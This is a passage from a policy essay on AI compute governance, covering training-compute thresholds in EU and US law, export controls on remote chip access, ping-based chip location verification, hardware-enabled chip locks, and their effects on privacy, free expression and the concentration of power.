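Some laws regulate training runs instead of hardware. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about the risks of new models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than US$500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

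Developers count the operations themselves, allowing for a cluster running below its theoretical speed. Twenty thousand chips at 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days at 40 per cent efficiency, perform about 4 x 10^25 operations, which would put the run under the European rules but not the Californian ones. A regulator who doubted the figure could check it against the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills, which is one reason to have a register as well.

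These laws have been enacted, and some are in force, so they are the most mature measures aimed specifically at AI. They apply to a few dozen companies at most and require documents about models and accidents, not users. They also prohibit very little. A developer that files the required documents may train a model of any size, whereas the proposed treaties would ban training above a threshold.

Biden's order also set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but it ended with the rest of the order.

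### Who rents the chips

A company that rents computing power owns no chips, so it does not appear in any register or buy anything that needs an export licence. Until recently, Chinese companies were generally allowed to use advanced Nvidia chips this way if the data centre was outside China, so Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate.

BIS tried to close the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the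 threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

TPP measures speed, whereas the European and Californian thresholds measure a total amount of work. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the American threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. At US$40,000 each, those chips would cost US$30 million. Running continuously at full speed, they would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The American threshold is therefore far above anything a private person would rent, but low enough to cover a customer who could train a fairly large model.

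The rule also adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one system, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by using several buildings. It applies to later changes of use, and providers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Data centres and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, according to the rule as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Separately, sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the Commerce Department thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from there.

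The rules for legal sales to China also include customer checks. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must show, among other things, that procedures exist for identifying customers and controlling remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

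All these checks identify the customer. IAPS separates that from establishing where the chips are and what they are doing, which is the hardest of the three. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between them, which may be enough to tell a large training run from a website. Learning what the customer is training would usually require looking at code or data. The American rule does not go that far. It concerns nationality and quantity, so a dangerous project by a company from a friendly country would pass.

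### Locating a chip by its reply

Pings could show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

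That is a circle of about 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of India, but it can still be small enough to rule out China, which is what export officials care about. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Japan is harder, because Shanghai is only about 880 km from Fukuoka. A regulator would need a quicker reply there, which a chip actually in a Fukuoka data centre could easily give. Using several servers narrows the location further, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

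Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is normally much closer than the limit. These errors can only make a chip look farther away than it is, because no signal can travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) concludes that the method is less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. The method's security depends on the key staying inside the right chip.

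Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than US$1 million. CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety legislation, notes that modern processors already have "remote attestation", which lets a chip prove its identity and settings to a distant computer. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that nobody has tampered with their machines.

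The server receives a chip's identity, a time and a distance, but no information about the work the chip is doing or who ordered that work. This is an advantage for anyone worried about surveillance, but it limits what the pings can verify. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* correctly argues that a chip's position cannot show whether a processor in Singapore is serving an American company's regional customers or belongs to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Pings could therefore supplement the ownership checks on cloud customers but could not replace them.

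In October 2026, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

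The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, on cost. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. With so many scenarios, the ranking probably does not depend on one favorable assumption, though simulations cover only the possibilities their designers allow. CSET recommends a ping system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

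Pings have "serious limitations", Feldgoise told Tavenner. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he called the number of smugglers the extra expense would deter "unknowable", and he thinks no enforcement system could stop smuggling altogether. The study therefore shows which method is more cost-effective, but leaves open how much smuggling would remain.

Someone also has to investigate the leads. Suppose that a million chips are abroad and one in a hundred stops responding in a given month because of repairs, network faults or a move to another building. That would produce 10,000 alerts a month, most of them innocent, for an agency whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls extremely constrained. False alarms were also the main difficulty with Bostrom's panopticon, but here a data-centre manager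 would have to explain them, rather than a member of the public under surveillance.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House followed within a week. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes the bill's original aim as a location check on every advanced chip under export control.

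The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment, but the mechanism could be software, hardware, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Because pings are only one option, the department could satisfy the law with a method that CSET considers insecure. Companies would also have to report any chips whose location they could not confirm and any sign of tampering. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that the original draft allowed about half as much time for most of these steps.

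Industry has objected mainly on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different view from within Nvidia. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who is one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said to him in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this rests on the word of a supporter of the bill.

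Nvidia's conduct since then fits Foster's account fairly well. The company already had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across different sites and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use the tool. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. The claim that tracking is impossible therefore looks weak, though doubts about precision, security and staffing remain reasonable.

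The bill now seems likely to pass. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so the deadlines and the choice of mechanisms could still change. Two other bills in the group would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

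### Rules built into the chip

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would go beyond finding chips and control whether they run. Operating an advanced processor would require a licence, which a computer would verify before the chip could connect.

Engineers have proposed several ways to control AI chips. One is a metered licence, a version of the renewable lock that Aguirre favours. The chip contains a counter, and the manufacturer or a regulator issues a signed digital permit for a certain number of operations or a certain period. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows down. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless even if nobody found it. The issuer would learn which chips had applied for renewal and who owned them, but not what the chips had computed.

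Another proposal limits which chips may connect to one another. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A chip that could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of a few hundred others would therefore be poor at training but still good for running finished models. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed both ideas in 2024. The connection limit is unusual among chip controls because it requires no reports once the chip leaves the factory. Large legitimate developers would need exemptions, however, and the regulator would have to keep track of them. The limit would also weaken if developers learned to train well over slow connections, and it would not stop someone from running a copied model on a few dozen chips.

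Attested training is meant to show what a cluster has been used for. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a record of the run, including the data and settings. Inspectors later pick some chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to account for them. They can also repeat a short stretch of the training to check that it leads from one recorded state to the next. As with missing chips, a small sample can be enough. If a secret project used a tenth of a cluster, 50 randomly chosen chips would include at least one from the project 99.5 per cent of the time. Unlike the earlier measures, this one examines the work itself, which involves a company's most valuable secrets, so most versions try to let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the data behind it.

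The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, developed by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside a casing that detects attempts to open it, and would see all the instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could, for example, check that a training run stayed below an agreed size and block any run that exceeded it. Because the check would happen inside the casing, nobody outside would need to receive the data. The rules could be changed later with the consent of the parties holding the keys, so it would matter a great deal who those parties were.

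Remote attestation, which the other mechanisms all rely on, is the only one in wide commercial use. Metered licences are probably the easiest to add, since they resemble the activation locks on phones. Attested training is still a research problem at the scale of a leading model, and no manufacturer sells a chip with a flexHEG processor. Its casing would be the hard part, because it would have to resist tampering by an owner that might be a government with its own laboratories and years to work on it.

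Changes to the hardware would also affect only new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips made before the change would make up an eighth of it after three years. But together they could still train any model that they could train on the day the new chips went on sale.

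## Which freedoms does controlling chips spare, and which does it limit?

Bostrom's freedom tags would require everyone alive to wear a camera around their neck. The American chip rules now in force restrict most people's freedom far less, because they mostly require exporters and data-centre companies to know who their customers are. But a rule that only a few companies must obey can still limit what everyone else is able to do, and a lock built into a chip limits people in a way that an ordinary law does not.

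### How many people would answer to an inspector

In 2023, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 AI chips for a couple of months at a time (Wiblin and Heim, 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). He was describing training runs that cost a few million dollars, which many more organisations can afford today.

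Nobody seems to have repeated his count, though there are newer counts of models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) estimated that three or four models exceeded the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30. The leading companies have each released several such models, so even after another year and a half of growth, the threshold probably affects a few dozen developers.

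A stricter regime would involve many more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which governments would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Nobody has published a count of those clusters, but if the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 5 per cent of them are in small clusters averaging 50 each, there are about 20,000 small clusters.

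| Control | Who answers to the authorities | Rough number | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim's 2023 group, ordering 1,000 chips for months | Organisations | Under 100 | Under 1 in 80 million |
| Reporting duty at 10^25 FLOP | Developers | A few dozen | About 1 in 200 million |
| MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents | Cluster owners | 20,000, on the assumptions above | 1 in 400,000 |
| Freedom tags | Everyone | 8 billion | Everyone |

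Organisations employ people, so the last column understates how many people chip controls would affect. If each of the 20,000 owners had ten staff who dealt with inspectors, the limit would involve 200,000 people, still only 1 in 40,000 worldwide. Most of them would be answering questions about their employer's equipment.

### What changes for everyone else

The two approaches differ most in how they affect private life. A freedom tag records everything, including arguments and visits to the doctor, while a chip register records serial numbers and addresses. Even cloud companies, whose machines run other people's software, normally learn little beyond how much computing each customer uses. Heim gave the example of Netflix, which rents computers from Amazon, a competitor in video streaming, because it trusts that Amazon cannot see what it does with them.

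Governments would learn much more under MIRI's draft. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show all the code and data to on-site American and Chinese inspectors and wait for their written approval. Training data can include medical and bank records, so the rule could affect people who have never owned an AI chip. Scher and colleagues try to protect this data by requiring a log of who has looked at it and forbidding inspectors to take any of it away. But the inspecting body could refuse a run if it considered its access insufficient, so a hospital that wanted to protect its patients' records might have to give up the project.

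Chip controls also don't stop governments from spying on their citizens. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, so police could still use them to read messages.

How much chip rules restrict speech and research depends on which other measures come with them. A limit on large training runs affects one activity that needs a building full of equipment, whereas a microphone around everyone's neck would affect every conversation. American courts have given computer code some protection as speech, notably in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. A law against publishing a model's weights might therefore face a constitutional challenge that a limit on assembling 100,000 chips would probably avoid. However, the MIRI draft would also ban some AI research, since better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and this would restrict scientists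 in a way that chip limits alone would not.

The freedom to own and use computers is an exception, because chip controls restrict it more than the panopticon does. In Bostrom's scheme people may buy any computer they like, since the tag films the screen. MIRI's treaty would limit what people may own without supervision to the computing power of sixteen H100s, which cost about US$500,000 in 2025. That is a high limit for an individual, equal to about 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards. It would mainly affect businesses, universities and hospitals with a few servers, some of which would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. But many organisations keep their own machines because they do not want to depend on somebody else's.

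Chip controls would end anonymity only for people who buy or rent computing power in bulk, whereas freedom tags would end it for everyone. Heim and colleagues argue that checking the identity of direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing would put almost no burden on consumers. That depends on the threshold staying well above ordinary use. American banks have had to report cash transactions above US$10,000 since the early 1970s. Inflation lowered the real value of that amount, and by 2023 banks were filing more than 20 million reports a year. Similarly, as chips get faster, more ordinary users would reach a fixed threshold for computing power, and a regulator that never revised it could eventually be checking the identity of students.

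Most chip controls preserve the presumption of innocence. Bostrom's system watches everyone in case they are guilty, and its false alarms would affect the public. Inspecting a data centre implies no more suspicion than inspecting a restaurant kitchen. But under one clause of the MIRI draft, governments "shall" assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the treaty's limits is aiming to create artificial superintelligence. A company that miscounted its operations would immediately be suspected of the gravest offence in the treaty. This seems harsh, even for a small and well-advised group of companies. A rule that punished the excess itself would need no presumption about motive.

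### How surveillance affects lawful behaviour

People often change their behavior when they think someone is watching, even if they have done nothing wrong. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency was collecting internet data.

Jonathon Penney (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views dropped by between a fifth and a third, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend began to fall. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, and presumably few of the people who stopped reading were terrorists. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and its main trading partners, and found that people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get a searcher into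 trouble with the American government. These studies compare periods before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. But both found the effect mainly in topics that people who feared surveillance would be expected to avoid.

A survey and an experiment also suggest that surveillance discourages some people from speaking. In a 2013 survey by PEN, a free-expression association, about one in six American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic because of surveillance. The respondents were volunteers, so worried writers may have been more likely to answer. In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government monitored the internet, then asked whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made those with minority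 opinions less willing to speak.

Sören Preibusch (2015) found that public interest in privacy rose after the Snowden revelations but soon faded, and that few people permanently switched to more private tools. However, Americans in 2013 knew only that software might be scanning their messages, and a tag that constantly films its wearer would be a much stronger reminder of being watched. A closer comparison may be East Germany, where the secret police relied on a huge network of informants. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties with different numbers of informants and found that, years after the state had disappeared, people in counties with more informants trusted one another less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

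A register of data centres could frighten some researchers, though none of this suggests it would frighten people away from Wikipedia. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which investigated alleged theft of research and trade secrets. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 university scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research there, although the department had charged very few scientists. American chip rules also depend on whether a customer's parent company is Chinese, and nobody has measured whether that discourages lawful research by people with Chinese names or colleagues.

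### A right to compute

Supporters of a "right to compute" think that limits on hardware are already limits on people. In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to adopt such a right. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny, and it is the hardest a government can face. The government must show that its aim is of the highest importance, that the rule is needed to achieve it, and that a less restrictive rule would not work.

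The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include "analog" tools, which would probably cover a slide rule. It names four compelling interests: requiring risk plans for AI that runs critical infrastructure, and addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres. The list omits catastrophic risk, but it is not exhaustive. As the bill moved through the legislature, its title changed from requiring "shutdown capabilities" for AI in critical infrastructure to requiring a risk management policy.

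A register limited to the largest clusters could probably pass the test, because it would affect few owners and leave them free to use their machines. A lock on every chip sold would be harder to defend, since a court could ask why the state had not tried a register first. The question has little practical importance for now, because the act does not override federal law. The American export rules are all federal, and a domestic law implementing a treaty would be too.

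Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute makes the supporters' case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He argues that the state should punish harmful conduct and leave tools alone, and that strict scrutiny only requires the government to prove that it needs a restriction. He objects to President Biden's reporting thresholds as arbitrary. His principle works well for fraud and harassment, where a court can compensate the victim and jail the offender. It fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because punishment would not deter them and no court could compensate the people of a destroyed city. Heim and colleagues sensibly propose relying on penalties after the fact for most harms from AI, and using chip controls only where the damage would be too great to compensate.

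Other states have been slower. Soon after Montana acted, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted its own *Right to Compute Act* in nearly the same words. By late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) listed five right-to-compute bills, most of them based on ALEC's model. Two were in New Hampshire, and Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia had one each. One of the New Hampshire proposals, a constitutional amendment, had already failed. The other would have based the right partly on privacy as well as property and free expression, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). Legislators sent it for further study instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124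 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho bill failed in committee. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but in August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* still showed no vote by the full House.

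Right-to-compute laws protect citizens mainly against cities, counties and regulators. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state interference with local government, said in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that technology companies want to build data centres and sell AI products without local limits. The texts of the laws give her some support. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* binds local governments and state agencies but expressly excludes the legislature from its definition of an agency. Montana's act covers the whole state, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception into the next law. An individual with an unpopular use for a computer would therefore have little protection from the legislature, which is the body most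 likely to ban it.

### Locks instead of laws

In a 2011 talk called *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones a regulator dislikes. The closest anyone can get, he said, is a computer with hidden software that watches its owner and intervenes. In his view, controlling the machine always means spying on the person who uses it.

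Nvidia has tried something close to what Doctorow described. In February 2021 it released a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran at about half speed. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 other programmers had defeated the limit completely. Doctorow's argument explains the failure fairly well. But the card slowed mining without reporting its owners to anyone, so his claim that such limits must involve spying is too strong.

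A remote connection to a device gives its controller more power. In July 2009 Amazon deleted electronic editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after finding that the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the price and later apologised. A bookshop in the same position could not have gone into people's homes to take the books back. Jonathan Zittrain had warned the year before, in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, that devices tied to their makers would let governments enforce rules almost perfectly, including bad ones.

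The legal philosopher Roger Brownsword argues that people lose a moral choice when the state redesigns the world to make an act impossible, which he calls technological management. If the act is only illegal, people can still do it and have to decide whether they should. A driver who slows down near a school out of concern for the children is acting well, but if a speed limiter slows the car, the driver has made no such choice. Brownsword fears that people who rarely choose to do right will get worse at it, and that they will lose the chance to refuse a rule they think is wrong.

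A society can learn that a rule is bad when people disobey it, and a control that makes disobedience impossible prevents this. *To Save Everything, Click Here* (Morozov, 2013) gives the example of Rosa Parks, who was arrested in 1955 for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. A boycott followed, and the courts struck down the law. If the bus had been able to enforce the seating rules by design, she could not have refused, and there would have been no arrest to protest.

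Chip controls that look alike can leave companies with different amounts of freedom to disobey. A company can openly break a reporting rule or train a model above the size limit, then defend itself in court and perhaps persuade the public. If its chips stop working when a permit expires, it can only apply for another permit. Such a lock restricts the freedom to disobey much as Bostrom's panopticon would, where police would arrive before anyone could finish a forbidden act.

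Some acts, though, such as using nuclear weapons, are so destructive that nobody should be able to attempt them, even as a protest. Brownsword accepts this in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), where he puts protecting the basic conditions of human existence first among a regulator's duties and allows technological management for that purpose. A lock that blocked only the training of a system able to kill billions would meet his standard. But regulators would set the limit by counting operations, so chip locks would take effect long before anyone could be sure that a model was that dangerous, and much of what they prevented would be harmless.

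### Presses, typewriters and telephones

Governments have often controlled machines to control speech. England's Licensing Act of 1662 aimed to reduce London's master printers to twenty and let officials search for unlicensed presses. It regulated very few people directly, yet it affected what everyone in the country could read until Parliament let it lapse in 1695. Counting only the people a law regulates directly can therefore understate how much freedom it takes away.

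In Romania, a 1983 decree under Nicolae Ceaușescu required anyone who owned a typewriter to register it with the police and give them a sample of its type. Each typewriter's type has small irregularities, so the police could use the samples to match an anonymous leaflet to the machine's owner. They could also refuse to let people they considered a danger to the state own a typewriter. Carmen Bugan describes in her memoir *Burying the Typewriter* (2012) how her father typed leaflets against the regime on a second, unregistered machine and hid it in the garden. The control was oppressive partly because it restricted a tool that ordinary people used to express themselves, and partly because it helped the police find out who had written what.

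The United States proposed something milder in 1993. The Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, would have encrypted telephone calls, but the government would have kept a copy of every chip's key. Two agencies would each have held half of the key, and police with legal authority could have combined the halves to listen to calls. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the key offered less protection than it seemed to. Use of the chip was officially voluntary, but documents that campaigners obtained in 1995 showed that the FBI and the NSA had privately concluded that the plan would work only if it became compulsory. By then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had shown how users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Hardly anyone bought phones with the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

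| Control | Applies to an everyday means of expression | Reveals what people say or who wrote it | Lets officials refuse particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter register | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip register and location pings | No | No | No |
| Metered chip licences | No | No | Yes |
| MIRI's inspection of training runs | No | Sometimes | Yes |

The present chip rules have little in common with the typewriter decree, though governments can refuse export licences because of a customer's nationality. Stricter controls would resemble the decree in that whoever issues permits could refuse them to critics. The first column could also change, because people increasingly write, search and read with the help of models that run in AI data centres. Like a government that licenses printing presses, one that could turn off a particular company's chips might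 be able to shut down a model whose answers it disliked and silence the people who relied on it.

### Who would hold the switch

Heim and colleagues accept that compute controls could infringe civil liberties, help incumbents and entrench authoritarian rule, and write that "some things are better ungoverned". The blogger thedavidsj goes much further in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, arguing that whoever ran a strict system of controls would control one of the world's most important resources and could use it to stay in power permanently. The blogger thinks this is a bad time to build such a system because democracy is weakening in many countries, and suspects that the danger of permanent tyranny exceeds the danger the controls would remove.

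thedavidsj also rejects the comparison with uranium. A power station can account for its uranium without anyone watching the households that use the electricity. AI chips do the useful work themselves, so separating dangerous uses from harmless ones means looking at what users are doing. The blogger, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way round this and concluded that there probably was none. This is the judgement of one expert, who supports some export controls and customer checks. It is a strong objection to broad control of how people use chips, and a weaker one to a register or to a limit on how many chips a cluster may connect, since neither requires anyone to examine the work.

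Governments can also use chip controls for new purposes. The US introduced its chip export controls for national security, but in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Officials were by then using a security measure to raise money. Someone who controlled the licences for every large AI cluster could demand other things, such as favourable treatment from a company's chatbot.

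Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their proposed treaty, including centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse. If nobody stops the race to superintelligence, they expect a private company to build it with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Stopping its development would give societies time to decide who should control it.

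This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it would concentrate power. Someone who doubts either point would be accepting a definite new power to prevent a speculative one. The reply also assumes that the regime would prevent the concentration rather than move it. The draft would gather most of the world's AI chips into places known to the American and Chinese governments, the two governments best able to build superintelligence. Each would watch the other, which protects against cheating by one of them, but nobody would be in a position to stop both.

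MIRI suggests multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but gives few details. The draft treaty starts with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, and each can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The veto protects against reckless expansion of the restrictions. But a government that found them useful against its own critics or competitors could also refuse to raise a threshold that everyone else thought too low. The technical body's director could tighten some limits for up to thirty days without waiting for the council. Companies and citizens would have no vote, and other states would have one only if they joined the council.

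Heim and colleagues discuss a form of shared control that could include more parties. Cryptographers can divide a digital key so that a risky training run starts only if several holders approve, much as American nuclear weapons already need codes from more than one person. This prevents any holder from acting alone, but it doesn't ensure that the holders are independent of one another, as the Clipper chip's two agencies were not, or that any of them cares about people who hold no key.

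Another common proposal is to publish the source code of any monitoring software, so that outsiders can check that it collects only what the law allows. This would make it much harder to expand the monitoring quietly, but only if the chips run the published code. Remote attestation could provide evidence that they do, if people trust the company that made the chip and the keys inside it. That trust may be in dispute for a Chinese data centre with American chips, or for an American one whose owner fears the government.

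The simplest safeguard is to collect less. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, review the thresholds regularly and use privacy-preserving methods where possible. Heim and colleagues add whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, public reports and appeals to a court. A regulator that holds only the serial numbers and locations of chips has little information it could use to persecute anyone, but if it can also turn the machines off, it could persecute people that way.

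Courts and inspectors work as safeguards in countries where they are already independent. They would offer little protection to a company in a state where the government controls the judges, and a worldwide treaty would have to include such states. If the controls expired unless legislatures renewed them, democracies would have a regular chance to withdraw, but developers could also wait for the expiry date. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, and leave open exactly how to decide when it is safe to end them.

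## How long will dangerous AI need large numbers of chips?

The chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty can work for decades only if dangerous models continue to require many more chips than an unmonitored group can collect. That is doubtful because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, chips are getting cheaper, and China is building a chip industry outside American control.

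Peter Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, lists these and other developments in *The Closing Window*. He thinks governments would find the spread of hardware hard to reverse, and progress in methods almost impossible. They could in principle buy chips back, but they can't take back an idea that people have already read. He also expects no clear warning before control fails, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. A rough calculation can still show how much time there might be.

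### The time a chip limit buys

Suppose that a capability takes C0 FLOP of training today, that a small group can perform C1 FLOP, and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After T years the requirement is C0/g^T. The group can meet it once that equals C1, which happens when

T = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Under MIRI's draft, the largest cluster that anyone could own without supervision is sixteen H100s. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but real training runs waste part of that. Assuming they use half, the cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP requires 400 times as much. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the cluster's owner could close that gap in about 5.5 years (ln 400 / ln 3).

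A single consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, falls further short. It counts as about a third of an H100, so at half speed it performs about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, roughly 19,000 times too little.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Sixteen H100s reach 10^26 FLOP | One RTX 4090 reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 12.7 years | 21 years |
| 3 times | 5.5 years | 9.0 years |
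| 10 times | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The card has 48 times less computing power than the cluster, but the wait is only about two-thirds longer because it depends on the logarithm of the gap between the computing power needed now and what the hardware provides. Tightening a limit therefore gains little time. Halving the permitted cluster from sixteen H100s to eight would add about seven and a half months if the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about two months if it falls by a factor of 60.

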